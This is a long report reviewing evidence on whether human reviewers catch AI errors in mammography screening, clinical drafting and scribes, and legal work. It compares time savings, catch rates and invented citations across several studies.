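The radiologists Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald objected in an editorial that the study's minimum follow-up of 180 days was too short to assess missed cancers, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. In a February 2026 talk, Vejborg still listed interval cancers as the next thing to study.

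| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany | Capital Region, Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparison** | Random assignment | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Before and after |
| **Low-risk scans** | One reader | Two readers | One reader |
| **Change in readings** | 44% fewer | None | 33.5% fewer |
| **Cancers found per 1,000, with AI / without** | 6.4 / 5.0 | 6.7 / 5.7 (adjusted) | 8.2 / 7.0 |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000, with AI / without** | 1.55 / 1.76 | Not in the 2025 results | Not in the 2024 results |

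### The threshold sets the saving

MASAI cut readings by 44% and Denmark by 33.5% because the two programmes stopped using a second reader at different scores. Both used Transpara, so the difference is little evidence of better software. If a share p of scans goes to one radiologist instead of two, the number of readings falls by p/2. Denmark sent 66.9% of scans to a single reader, which cut readings by 33.5%. MASAI's 44% reduction implies a share of about 88%.

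Ciurescu and colleagues decline to average the workload savings that different studies report, because they argue that the saving depends on the threshold the operator chooses and is not a property of the technology. Denmark, for example, raised the highest score for single reading from 5 to 7 in May 2022. As long as one person reads every scan, the saving cannot exceed 50%. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody in Germany had read the scans tagged normal, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

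A programme needs to know how many cancers lie below the threshold. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* gives an estimate from Norwegian records. When an AI system ranked past scans, the least suspicious 70% contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that double reading had found (1.8%) and 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers (34.5%). A programme that stopped reading those scans would have missed the 107. If it had kept one reader for them, that reader would have had to find the same cancers alone. A buyer who sees an advertised saving of 44% should ask for the corresponding figures at the threshold that produces it.

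### Readings and hours

None of the three studies measured how many hours AI saved compared with unaided work. Triage removes the quicker readings. In Germany, radiologists using AI averaged 39 seconds on scans tagged normal and 67 seconds on the rest. At those speeds, dropping one of the two readings for every scan tagged normal would remove 30% of readings but only 23% of reading time. Eisemann and colleagues had no reading times from the comparison group, so they could not tell whether the tag made radiologists faster or the tagged scans were simply easier to read.

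Reading screening scans is also a small part of a breast radiologist's job. Hovda and colleagues collected staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres and assumed one minute per reading, above the recorded average of 41 seconds. On that assumption, screen reading took 6.5 person-years annually, or 9% of the radiologists' work. Replacing one of the two readers with AI for every scan would free 4.5% of their time.

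A small rise in recalls could use up the time AI saves, because each recalled woman takes a radiologist about an hour. Hovda and colleagues calculate that if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra appointments would take more time than the AI had saved. They put the break-even rate at about 4.9%.

In MASAI, extra recalls offset only a small part of the reading saved. In its first analysis, recall rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, or two more recalls per 1,000 women. Vejborg estimates that one recall takes as much work as 30 to 50 readings, so those two would add the equivalent of 60 to 100 readings, while triage saved about 880. MASAI therefore probably did save time, but less than 44% of reading time and much less than 44% of a radiologist's week.

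### How often did readers catch the AI's mistakes?

MASAI's main results compare whole screening arrangements, so they don't show how often radiologists caught cancers that the AI had ranked low. The Danish and German results give part of this rate, the number of cancers caught. Danish radiologists found 14 cancers among 53,438 scans that the AI had rated low risk. According to Vejborg, all 14 were new or had changed since the woman's last scan, and the radiologists had the earlier images while the AI did not. German radiologists using the AI viewer found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal.

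These counts show that the human reader adds something, but calculating a catch rate also requires the number of cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The Norwegian records allow a rough estimate for a different arrangement, in which two radiologists worked without AI. They found 107 (15%) of the 732 cancers in the 70% of exams the AI ranked least suspicious. Many of the others may not have been visible yet, so this understates how well the radiologists read. It still suggests that the cancers an AI ranks low are mostly ones that people also find hard to see. If so, a human check will catch fewer of the AI's misses than the radiologists' general accuracy would imply.

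The AI's classification may also affect how carefully radiologists examine a scan. Sánchez's review includes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI suggestions sharply reduced readers' accuracy. There may be a similar effect in PRAIM. Among scans that the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when at least one of them used the AI viewer and 2.3 per 10,000 when neither did. But these rates are based on 20 and 25 cancers, and the second group may have included more suspicious scans because radiologists chose which viewer to use. The AI users also recalled slightly more of these women (123 against 108 per 10,000), which would be unexpected if they had become complacent.

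Radiologists often overruled the AI when it flagged a scan as suspicious. In Denmark they recalled only 6.65% of the women whose scans it had rated intermediate or high risk, and in Germany they rejected about half of the safety-net alerts. Nobody yet knows how many of those rejections were right. Eisemann and colleagues planned to use two to three years of follow-up to see which of these women later developed cancer.

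### Other software and other countries

MASAI took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, points out these limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), although he considers the trial strong evidence overall. Ciurescu and colleagues rate the certainty of MASAI's detection result as moderate for similar reasons. Their review found randomised trials under way in Norway, the United States and Czechia, with about 558,000 women in total.

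Other prospective studies also found more cancers with AI, but the gains were smaller and the AI had different roles. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. Single-reader programmes have no second reading to drop, so they cannot achieve MASAI's workload saving.

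Even the same program may perform differently after an update. Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found in Norwegian screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of the interval cancers, which radiologists had missed.

The X-ray machines also affect how an AI system performs. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a UK programme where the vendor's recommended threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women. Local adjustment cut this to 13%, but a software upgrade on the X-ray machines then roughly tripled the rate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's system ran at 12 sites in England's screening service, without influencing care, its scores had shifted from those in earlier data and the threshold needed resetting.

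Lång says adoption is fairly simple because a hospital mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. That may be true in Swedish regions with the same equipment as MASAI. The British experience suggests that other programmes should test the threshold on their own scans first and repeat the test after every update. Lauritzen acknowledges that the Danish results depend on the reading protocol and on how radiologists interact with the AI.

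### What happens over years

Screening is meant to prevent deaths, but Sánchez notes that none of the three MASAI analyses measured breast cancer mortality. They also did not measure overdiagnosis, which means finding and treating a cancer that would never have harmed the woman.

Overdiagnosis is the greatest concern for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. Doctors usually treat it, although some cases would never spread. In PRAIM, it accounted for more than half of the extra cancers. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. In Denmark, the invasive share of detected cancers fell from 84.9% to 79.6%. Lee and Friedewald warned that higher detection might therefore fail to reduce interval cancers. In RSNA's *AI detects more breast cancers*, Lauritzen agrees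 that overdiagnosis and long-term outcomes need more research.

The MASAI results are partly reassuring. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, and Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. It will take many more years to establish whether finding them earlier saves lives.

Eisemann and colleagues point out that their data come from a learning phase, and that radiologists may use the system differently once they are familiar with it. A radiologist who has seen thousands of low-scoring scans turn out normal may start to look at such scans less closely. Long use could also erode skill, as one colonoscopy study in Sánchez's review suggests. MASAI enrolled women for 20 months, so its interval-cancer rate reflects the work of radiologists who were still fairly new to using the system.

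## What happens when AI drafts clinical text and a clinician signs it?

Breast-screening programmes can use interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, to estimate what their readers missed, but hospitals have no comparable record for AI-drafted text. If a doctor sends a patient wrong advice, or signs a note that leaves out an allergy, the error may never be discovered. To count such errors, researchers have to plant them or compare the finished text with its source, and most have measured time instead.

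Clinicians use AI drafts mainly to answer messages that patients send through a hospital's online portal and to write clinical notes after visits. An ambient scribe drafts the note from a recording of the conversation. About 30% of US physician practices now use AI scribes, according to *Predictive Analytics and Workflow Automation to Reduce Administrative Burden and Clinician Burnout* (Akosah and Hunt, 2026). Both tasks rely on a clinician reviewing each draft.

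### Errors in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in drafted replies. In their simulation, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

- a typing mistake in the name of a medication
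- out-of-date guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about a stomach bug for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two thirds of the four errors. The catch rate, about one third, was slightly below the 39% in the programming experiment. Only one physician caught all four. Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each error, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service.

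Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people per draft, sent the faulty drafts without any edits. At least four others therefore edited each faulty draft but left the error in. An employer could not have relied on edits as evidence that these physicians had checked the drafts.

Of the 20 physicians, 19 found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them and 15 considered them safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had sent a reply containing one of the errors.

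The experiment was small and no real patient was at risk. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, which is an unusually high rate. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention may have slipped because most of the drafts were fine. If so, doctors might miss even more in a real inbox, where serious errors should be rarer. But a doctor in practice often knows the patient, which might make errors easier to spot. The experiment also doesn't show how many mistakes the physicians would have made writing unaided, because all of them worked from AI drafts.

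In practice, doctors often ignore the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a live pilot in which clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, and only 2.6% with little or no editing. The 35% to 45% in the simulation therefore probably overstates how many drafts reach patients unchanged. The review also includes a test in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death, so a hospital could have a serious problem even if doctors used only a minority of such drafts.

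### Does a draft make replying faster?

Early trials in working hospitals found no time saving. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. Fifty-two volunteered to use the drafts and were randomly assigned to start immediately or three weeks later. The other 70 did not use them. The researchers designed the study to detect a 20% reduction in time.

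Across 10,679 replies, reading time rose by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Reading time ran until the physician clicked to begin a reply, so it included any time spent reading the draft. Replies were 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but this could be due to chance. In the group that started immediately, typical reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds, while typical writing time fell from 70 to 65 seconds. Tai-Seale and colleagues did not measure errors.

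A Dutch hospital had a similar result with 919 messages. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues report that doctors who kept at least a tenth of a draft's wording spent 14 fewer seconds writing than those who started from a blank page, but 19 more seconds reading. Total times were almost the same, at 153 and 157 seconds. The doctors chose when to use a draft, so the messages answered with drafts may have differed from those answered without them. Replies based on drafts were also longer, at 54 words compared with 34. The extra words may help patients, but nobody checked the replies for errors.

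*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much editing AI-drafted replies to patients would need. The study collected 146,000 conversations from one rural health system, used about 144,000 of them to train models, and tested drafts on three sets of messages, 700 in all. Dartmouth's July 2026 announcement of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, said physicians may spend more time editing AI replies than writing their own, but the study did not time any physicians.

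To make the estimate, a language model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. It calculated two shares. Precision (P) is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall (R) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covered. The score combines them:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

A score of 1 means the draft needs no editing, and a score of 0 means none of it is usable. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 on 100 partly synthetic messages. Its drafts covered 43% of what the clinicians wanted to say, but 80% of the text was surplus. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as a 26% reduction in editing, assuming that deleting text takes as much work as adding it. The real saving could be larger, since deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one, but the score leaves out the time spent reading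 the surplus.

A draft can score low without being wrong. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24. Much of the estimated editing therefore reflects differences between doctors in judgment and style. The study doesn't show how long editing takes or how many errors remain afterward.

Clinicians consistently asked about symptoms more often than the models did, in 36% of their replies compared with 2% for models without special instructions or training. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft said the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A hurried clinician could easily approve the draft,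 because it answers her message and contains nothing obviously false.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, says in the announcement that colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only if the doctor changes less than 30% of it. The team plans to measure editing times next.

Newer models probably need less editing than those in the hospital trials, which used GPT-4. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had drafted them. On a four-point scale of editing effort, drafts from the widely used Epic record system averaged 2.38, while drafts from systems using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.46 and 1.41. These ratings are the clinicians' impressions of effort,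 not measured editing times, and the study did not establish whether the drafts were safe.

### Time saved by ambient scribes

The evidence that AI saves time is stronger for visit notes. Afshar and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of an ambient scribe with 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin. According to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, the hospital could not give everyone the scribe at once, so the researchers randomised the order in which practitioners received it and compared those who had it with those still waiting. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports the results of the 24-week trial. Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two commercial scribes or to their usual way of working.

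The largest comparison, a study by Rotenstein and colleagues described in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, was not randomised. It covered 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions and compared changes in working time between the 1,809 who adopted AI scribes and the rest. A smaller study, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, followed 263 clinicians in six US health systems for 30 days.

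| Study | Comparison | Documentation time | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Afshar, 66 practitioners** | Random start dates | About 22 minutes less per day | Exhaustion score down 0.44 |
| **Lukac, 238 physicians** | Random assignment to two scribes or neither | Only one scribe beat usual care | Task load down |
| **Rotenstein, 8,581 clinicians** | Adopters and non-adopters | 16 minutes less per eight scheduled hours | 13.4 minutes less in the record system overall |
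| **Six US systems, 263 clinicians** | Before and after | Less time after hours | Burnout down from 51.9% to 38.8% |

The savings are real but modest, since sixteen minutes is about 3% of an eight-hour day. They also depend on the product, as the trial of two scribes shows. In *For the record*, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) call that trial's effects on time modest and note that time savings in other studies varied between clinicians. An emergency-department pilot in the scoping review found that AI scribes took longer than human ones.

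Akosah and Hunt found four US studies of scribes that measured work after hours. It fell in three and rose in one, while total documentation time fell in all four. Results on burnout also vary. It fell sharply in the six-system study, but that study had no control group and lasted only a month. In another US study, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 42.1% to 35.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

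The time saved by AI drafting can disappear once researchers count the time clinicians spend correcting the draft. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies that included editing time. Documentation time still fell by 0.72 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.99), but results differed greatly between studies. Small studies with disappointing results also appeared to be missing from the literature, so the true average reduction may be smaller.

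AI scribes can reduce documentation time without necessarily shortening the visit. In a primary care simulation reported in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, providers spent 36.3% of the encounter on documentation without a scribe and 11.2% with one, but the total length of the encounter did not differ significantly.

### Errors in visit notes

O'Kane and colleagues review tests of how often AI scribes make mistakes before anyone corrects them. Reported rates suggest that scribes invent 1.47% of the sentences in a note and wrongly omit 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript. Reviewers judged 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

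Even at these low rates, a draft can contain several errors because a visit contains many sentences. If a conversation has 200 sentences and the note has 40, the average draft would contain 0.6 invented sentences and 6.9 omissions at the reported rates. About 0.3 invented sentences and 1.2 omissions per draft would be serious. Most of the serious errors would be omissions, even though an omission is less likely to be serious than an invented sentence.

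Notes that clinicians write without AI also have gaps. When researchers compared AI with clinicians, the AI left out less information but made up more. O'Kane and colleagues also cite a nursing study in which staff failed to document about half of the patient problems they had discussed. An AI scribe could reduce omissions overall even if clinicians catch few of the omissions it makes. A fair test has to count errors in both kinds of note.

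Human review can work well on some drafts. O'Kane and colleagues report that it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor correcting dictation looks for words that differ from what they just said. An ambient scribe also selects what to include from a conversation and rewords it, so its mistakes can read as naturally as the rest of the note. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns against applying results from older speech-recognition systems directly to these products.

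Thorough correction also takes time. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI note, which would come to 90 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients.

### Why missing facts are harder to notice

A reviewer can find false statements by checking each claim in the draft, but finding every omission takes longer because the reviewer has to go through the source and check whether each important fact reached the draft. For a reply to a patient, the message and medical record are still available, but the source for a visit note is a conversation that has ended. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that clinicians usually have to check the note from memory, sometimes after several similar visits. Replaying a 15-minute recording at normal speed could use up most of the time saved that day.

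In Lijo's model, omissions therefore have a larger κ, and even a sensible reviewer will let more of them through.

A plausible draft can also lead a physician to stop looking for other explanations too early. The draft about the child with ketoacidosis offered an explanation for the symptoms, and only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem. But Biro's experiment is weak evidence that omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because no more than seven physicians caught any single error of either kind. O'Kane and colleagues base the general point on simulation studies and say only that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify.

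Some errors fall somewhere between invention and omission. Preston and colleagues give the example of a scribe turning a tentative discussion into a definite plan. The doctor and patient might have only talked about stopping a drug, but the note records a decision to stop it. A colleague who wasn't in the room and reads the note a week later cannot tell that stopping was only discussed.

### Why feeling less burdened is not evidence of good checking

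Many scribe studies measure how demanding clinicians find their work. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of clinical AI covering 2,885 health professionals. Several of the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate the effort, time pressure and mental demand of a task.

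With ambient scribes, perceived effort fell by 1.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.16) and time pressure by 1.46 (0.11 to 2.81). Both effects are large, but each estimate comes from only two studies. Mental demand and documentation time also fell in the pooled results, though either change could be due to chance. Diagnostic imaging tools and systems that give clinicians alerts or recommendations had mixed effects and sometimes increased workload.

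Three studies of burnout gave an odds ratio of 0.47, so the odds of burnout were about half as high with a scribe. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect was 0.25 to 0.86. Gong and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the effect at a new site would probably fall, of 0.06 to 3.82. Burnout could therefore almost disappear or become much more common at a hospital that introduces a scribe. The participants were volunteers who adopted the tools early, and other staff may respond differently.

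Workload scores and drafting times can both fall because clinicians type less or because they check less, and a clinician who skims will probably report the larger drop in workload. In Biro's experiment, 80% of the physicians said the drafts reduced their mental workload, but the average physician missed two thirds of the errors. None of the 21 studies used a validated instrument to measure the work of checking AI output or the tendency to trust it too readily.

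Workload can also fall without any saving in time. *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* describes a pilot by Garcia and colleagues in which 162 clinicians could use AI-drafted replies. Reply times did not change, but a four-question task load score fell from 61.31 to 47.26. Starting from a draft may be more pleasant than starting from a blank page. That helps exhausted doctors, who may also check more carefully when they are less tired. Researchers could test this by recording both workload and the share of draft errors that doctors catch.

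### Time and errors in the same clinicians

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) measured both how long nine eye surgeons in India took to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery and how good their answers were. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft, and a third told the model what to change. Two other surgeons then rated each answer without knowing which method was used.

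Writing an answer from scratch took an average of 52 seconds, while editing an AI draft took 28, a saving of 46%. Raters also judged the edited answers more accurate and more complete, and rated them harmful seven times, compared with 14 times for answers written from scratch.

The time saving came from drafts that the surgeons left unchanged. They changed only 23.6% of the drafts, and a changed draft took 50 seconds on average, almost as long as writing from scratch. The averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each unchanged draft. They corrected some clear mistakes, such as a statement that no needle goes into the eye during surgery. But one surgeon left in advice to wait a week before washing one's hair, although he would have said two weeks, because it was "not completely wrong".

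Sharma and colleagues did not plant errors or have raters judge the original drafts separately, so their results don't show how many of the AI's errors the surgeons caught. The drafts may have been good enough that review added little. The questions were also general and came with no medical record, so the surgeons didn't have to do the searching that makes a real inbox difficult.

Hu and colleagues include another comparison, by Tailor and colleagues, which used 21 questions about the retina. By their own estimates, specialists spent less time working with GPT-4 drafts than writing their own answers, and the answers they produced with the drafts received the best quality ratings overall. These questions had no planted errors either.

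The other reply studies assessed either missed errors or time, but not both. Biro and colleagues counted missed errors but did not include time among their outcomes, so their results don't show whether the physicians who caught more errors read more slowly. Tai-Seale's and Bootsma-Robroeks's teams timed real replies but did not check them for errors, so the longer reading times they found could mean careful checking or just more text to read.

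The scribe trials' results on time, exhaustion and task load don't show how many errors remained in the signed notes. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, researchers at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne describe keeping the records needed to count those errors: the transcript of each visit, the AI's uncorrected note and the clinician's final version. Comparing the three can show which errors the scribe made and which ones the clinician removed. The study had no group working without the scribe, so a trial of both time and safety would also need to time clinicians who write their own notes and count the errors in those notes.

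## What does the evidence show in law, finance and public benefits?

Most of the hospital studies of AI drafting measured either time or missed errors. A 2026 randomised trial of debt-collection cases measured both speed and accuracy in the same people and recorded what they did when the AI was wrong.

### Reviewing debt claims in Los Angeles

Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. Only 6% of people sued over a debt there respond, so in most cases nobody points out defects in the creditor's papers. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

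*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts from the original lender. The audit found that 4% of the cases had a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10% the debt buyer should have received less money, and in 32% it should have had to correct its papers first.

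The Default Assistant works through a case file, about 55 pages on average, one requirement at a time. It retrieves the pages most likely to matter and has GPT-4.1 pick out the relevant quotations and tables. Software then looks for each quotation in the original documents and discards any it cannot find. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation. Each quotation links to the original page, with the passage highlighted. The researchers chose this design because earlier experiments found that explanations without evidence can lead people to accept more wrong recommendations.

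After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case and seven requirements to judge. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool and gave everyone the same checklist and case files.

Students with the tool spent an average of 12.8 fewer seconds (26%) on each requirement, which saved about a minute and a half per case. They also judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for students without it. On two of the requirements, the time savings were only 18% and 7%, and chance could explain both. The tool helped most when students had to search many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment, and less when they had to trace who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning.

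Most of the improvement in overall accuracy came from aided students accepting valid papers that unaided students wrongly rejected. For the person being sued, the number of defective claims the reviewer stopped matters more.

| Kind of defect | Reviews of cases with the defect | Caught without the tool | Caught with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Should prevent judgment** | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| **Should reduce the amount** | 18 | 61% | 94% |
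| **Creditor should correct the papers** | 44 | 86% | 89% |

The first row amounts to nine catches instead of eight. The second is more encouraging, with 17 instead of 11, but these numbers are small.

### When the Default Assistant was wrong

The tool alone judged about 93% of requirements correctly. Students using it caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly.

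The students caught more than half of the tool's errors, but they were right only about one percentage point more often than the tool alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The averages suggest why. The tool was wrong on about 7% of requirements, so the students let through its errors on less than 4%, yet their final answers were wrong on about 6%. On at least 2% of requirements, then, the tool was right and the final answer was wrong, because a student either overrode the tool or ran out of time, in which case the website marked the unfinished requirement as satisfied. These added errors offset much of what the students gained by catching the tool's mistakes.

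The students were new to this work, had more than twice the time that court attorneys get, and used a checklist that the court does not normally provide. They used the tool for only one session. At the trial's speeds, an assisted student needed a little over four minutes for the seven requirements, about as long as a court attorney now spends on a case. The tool might therefore improve the court's accuracy more than it saves time. The researchers are planning a year-long study there, which could also show whether staff check less closely as they get used to the tool.

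### Highlights and summaries

An older experiment also found that people work faster when software points them to passages in the source. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, 206 students from nine US law schools read three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answered detailed questions about them. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) randomly gave them AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both, or neither. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research software, supplied the tool and employed two of the four researchers.

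Students with highlighting took an average of 941 seconds, 30% less than the 1,338 seconds taken by students without AI. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group. Students with highlighting were just as likely to scroll to the end of the document, and their written explanations were no shorter. Summaries alone saved no measurable time. Students with both summaries and highlighting were slower than those with highlighting alone, though the evidence for that difference is weak.

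The summaries probably failed to help because the questions asked for details they left out, though the experiment doesn't establish this. For example, one summary said that a company had tried to collect a debt using misleading information, but a student who needs to know in which state the company has an address for service still has to search the complaint. Shading on the text can shorten that search even if the student ignores the AI's interpretation of the case.

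Nielsen and colleagues drew only on the 58 complaints, out of 100, for which two attorneys had both judged the AI's summary ready to publish. Students therefore never saw a bad summary, and the highlighting also came from documents the model had handled well. The 30% saving applies only to good AI output, and the study doesn't show how often students would catch errors.

A smaller test by Norkute and colleagues, which Nielsen's team describes, came closer to real review. Two legally trained employees checked AI summaries before publication. With highlighting, their time fell from 148 to 83 seconds per document, and they said they trusted the summaries more. Nobody scored the quality of the finished summaries, so the reviewers may have found errors more easily or checked less carefully.

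More recent trials cover research and writing. In a University of Minnesota study, law students who used AI early in a project produced better work more quickly, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. They also did better in later stages, when neither group had AI. The blog Midwest Frontier AI says the trial involved about 100 second- and third-year students using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the comparison group had AI only for final editing. These results show improvement in the finished work but do not include the share of the AI's errors that the students noticed.

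### The case that is not in the draft

A debt claim has a fixed list of requirements, so a missing document shows up as an unmet requirement, but legal argument has no such list. Suppose an AI drafts a brief that cites five cases. The lawyer opens each one and confirms that it exists, that the quotations match and that the court held what the brief says. The brief may still omit controlling authority, which is a decision the judge must follow, such as a higher court's contrary ruling on the same question. The lawyer's checks would miss that ruling because they cover only the cases the brief cites.

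Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on legal AI, concludes that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the research. That is slightly too strong, because a specialist may remember the missing case, or a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a given case, may turn it up. But both depend on knowledge from outside the draft. A lawyer who runs a fresh search on every important point will lose some of the time the AI saved.

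Williams cites a New York judge who described AI-generated filings that ignore controlling appellate decisions as a major problem. The other side in a contested case has a strong reason to look for the missing decisions, but in a default judgment no one appears for the other side, so the court's own review is the main protection.

Errors in a draft also differ in how easily a reviewer can find them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches each kind of mistake to a check. A database lookup exposes an invented case, and a citator shows whether a later court has overturned a real one. Someone has to read the case to discover that it doesn't support the point it is cited for. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute is likely to notice that the brief concedes something the client should have contested.

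Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same difficulty. One said the AI tools in two commercial research services produced reasonable-sounding text but often cited real cases that did not say what the tools claimed, so checking only that the cases exist would not catch the errors.

Software can do some of this checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) introduces a test built from 1,300 passages, most of them excerpts from real appeal briefs with planted errors. GPT-5, working with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors. It reliably identified invented cases and mismatched case names, but found only 52.8% of wrong page references. Its combined score for recall and precision was 55%, which implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test were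 faulty. Most real briefs should have a much smaller share of bad citations, so a lawyer using the same system would have to check even more false warnings for each real error.

### Invented citations in court filings

The best-known errors in legal AI are citations to cases that do not exist. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

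Quarterly case counts have fallen during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, a figure that will rise as the quarter finishes and he finds more decisions. He credits better AI models for most of the decline and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

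Each case involving a lawyer is an escaped error, because someone responsible for the filing sent it to court with false material in it. But the total cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Charlotin generally includes a case only when a court has found or implied that a party relied on invented material, so the database misses errors that no judge noticed. It also misses errors that lawyers caught before filing, so it cannot be used to calculate a catch rate either.

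The decline also does not show that lawyers are checking more carefully. If models invent fewer citations, fewer will reach the courts even if lawyers review their work as before. The evidence on whether models are inventing fewer is mixed. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT released between 2023 and 2025. The earliest versions invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations, the best version from 2024 did so for 1.23%, and GPT-5.1 did so for 6.57%. Later models may well have done better, which would fit the fall in cases during 2026.

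Even a low error rate adds up over a long document. The models in that experiment produced about 11 citations per document. If errors occur independently, a brief with ten citations has a 12% chance of at least one bad one at the 2024 rate and a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. If only one of the ten is bad, a lawyer who spot-checks two will usually miss it.

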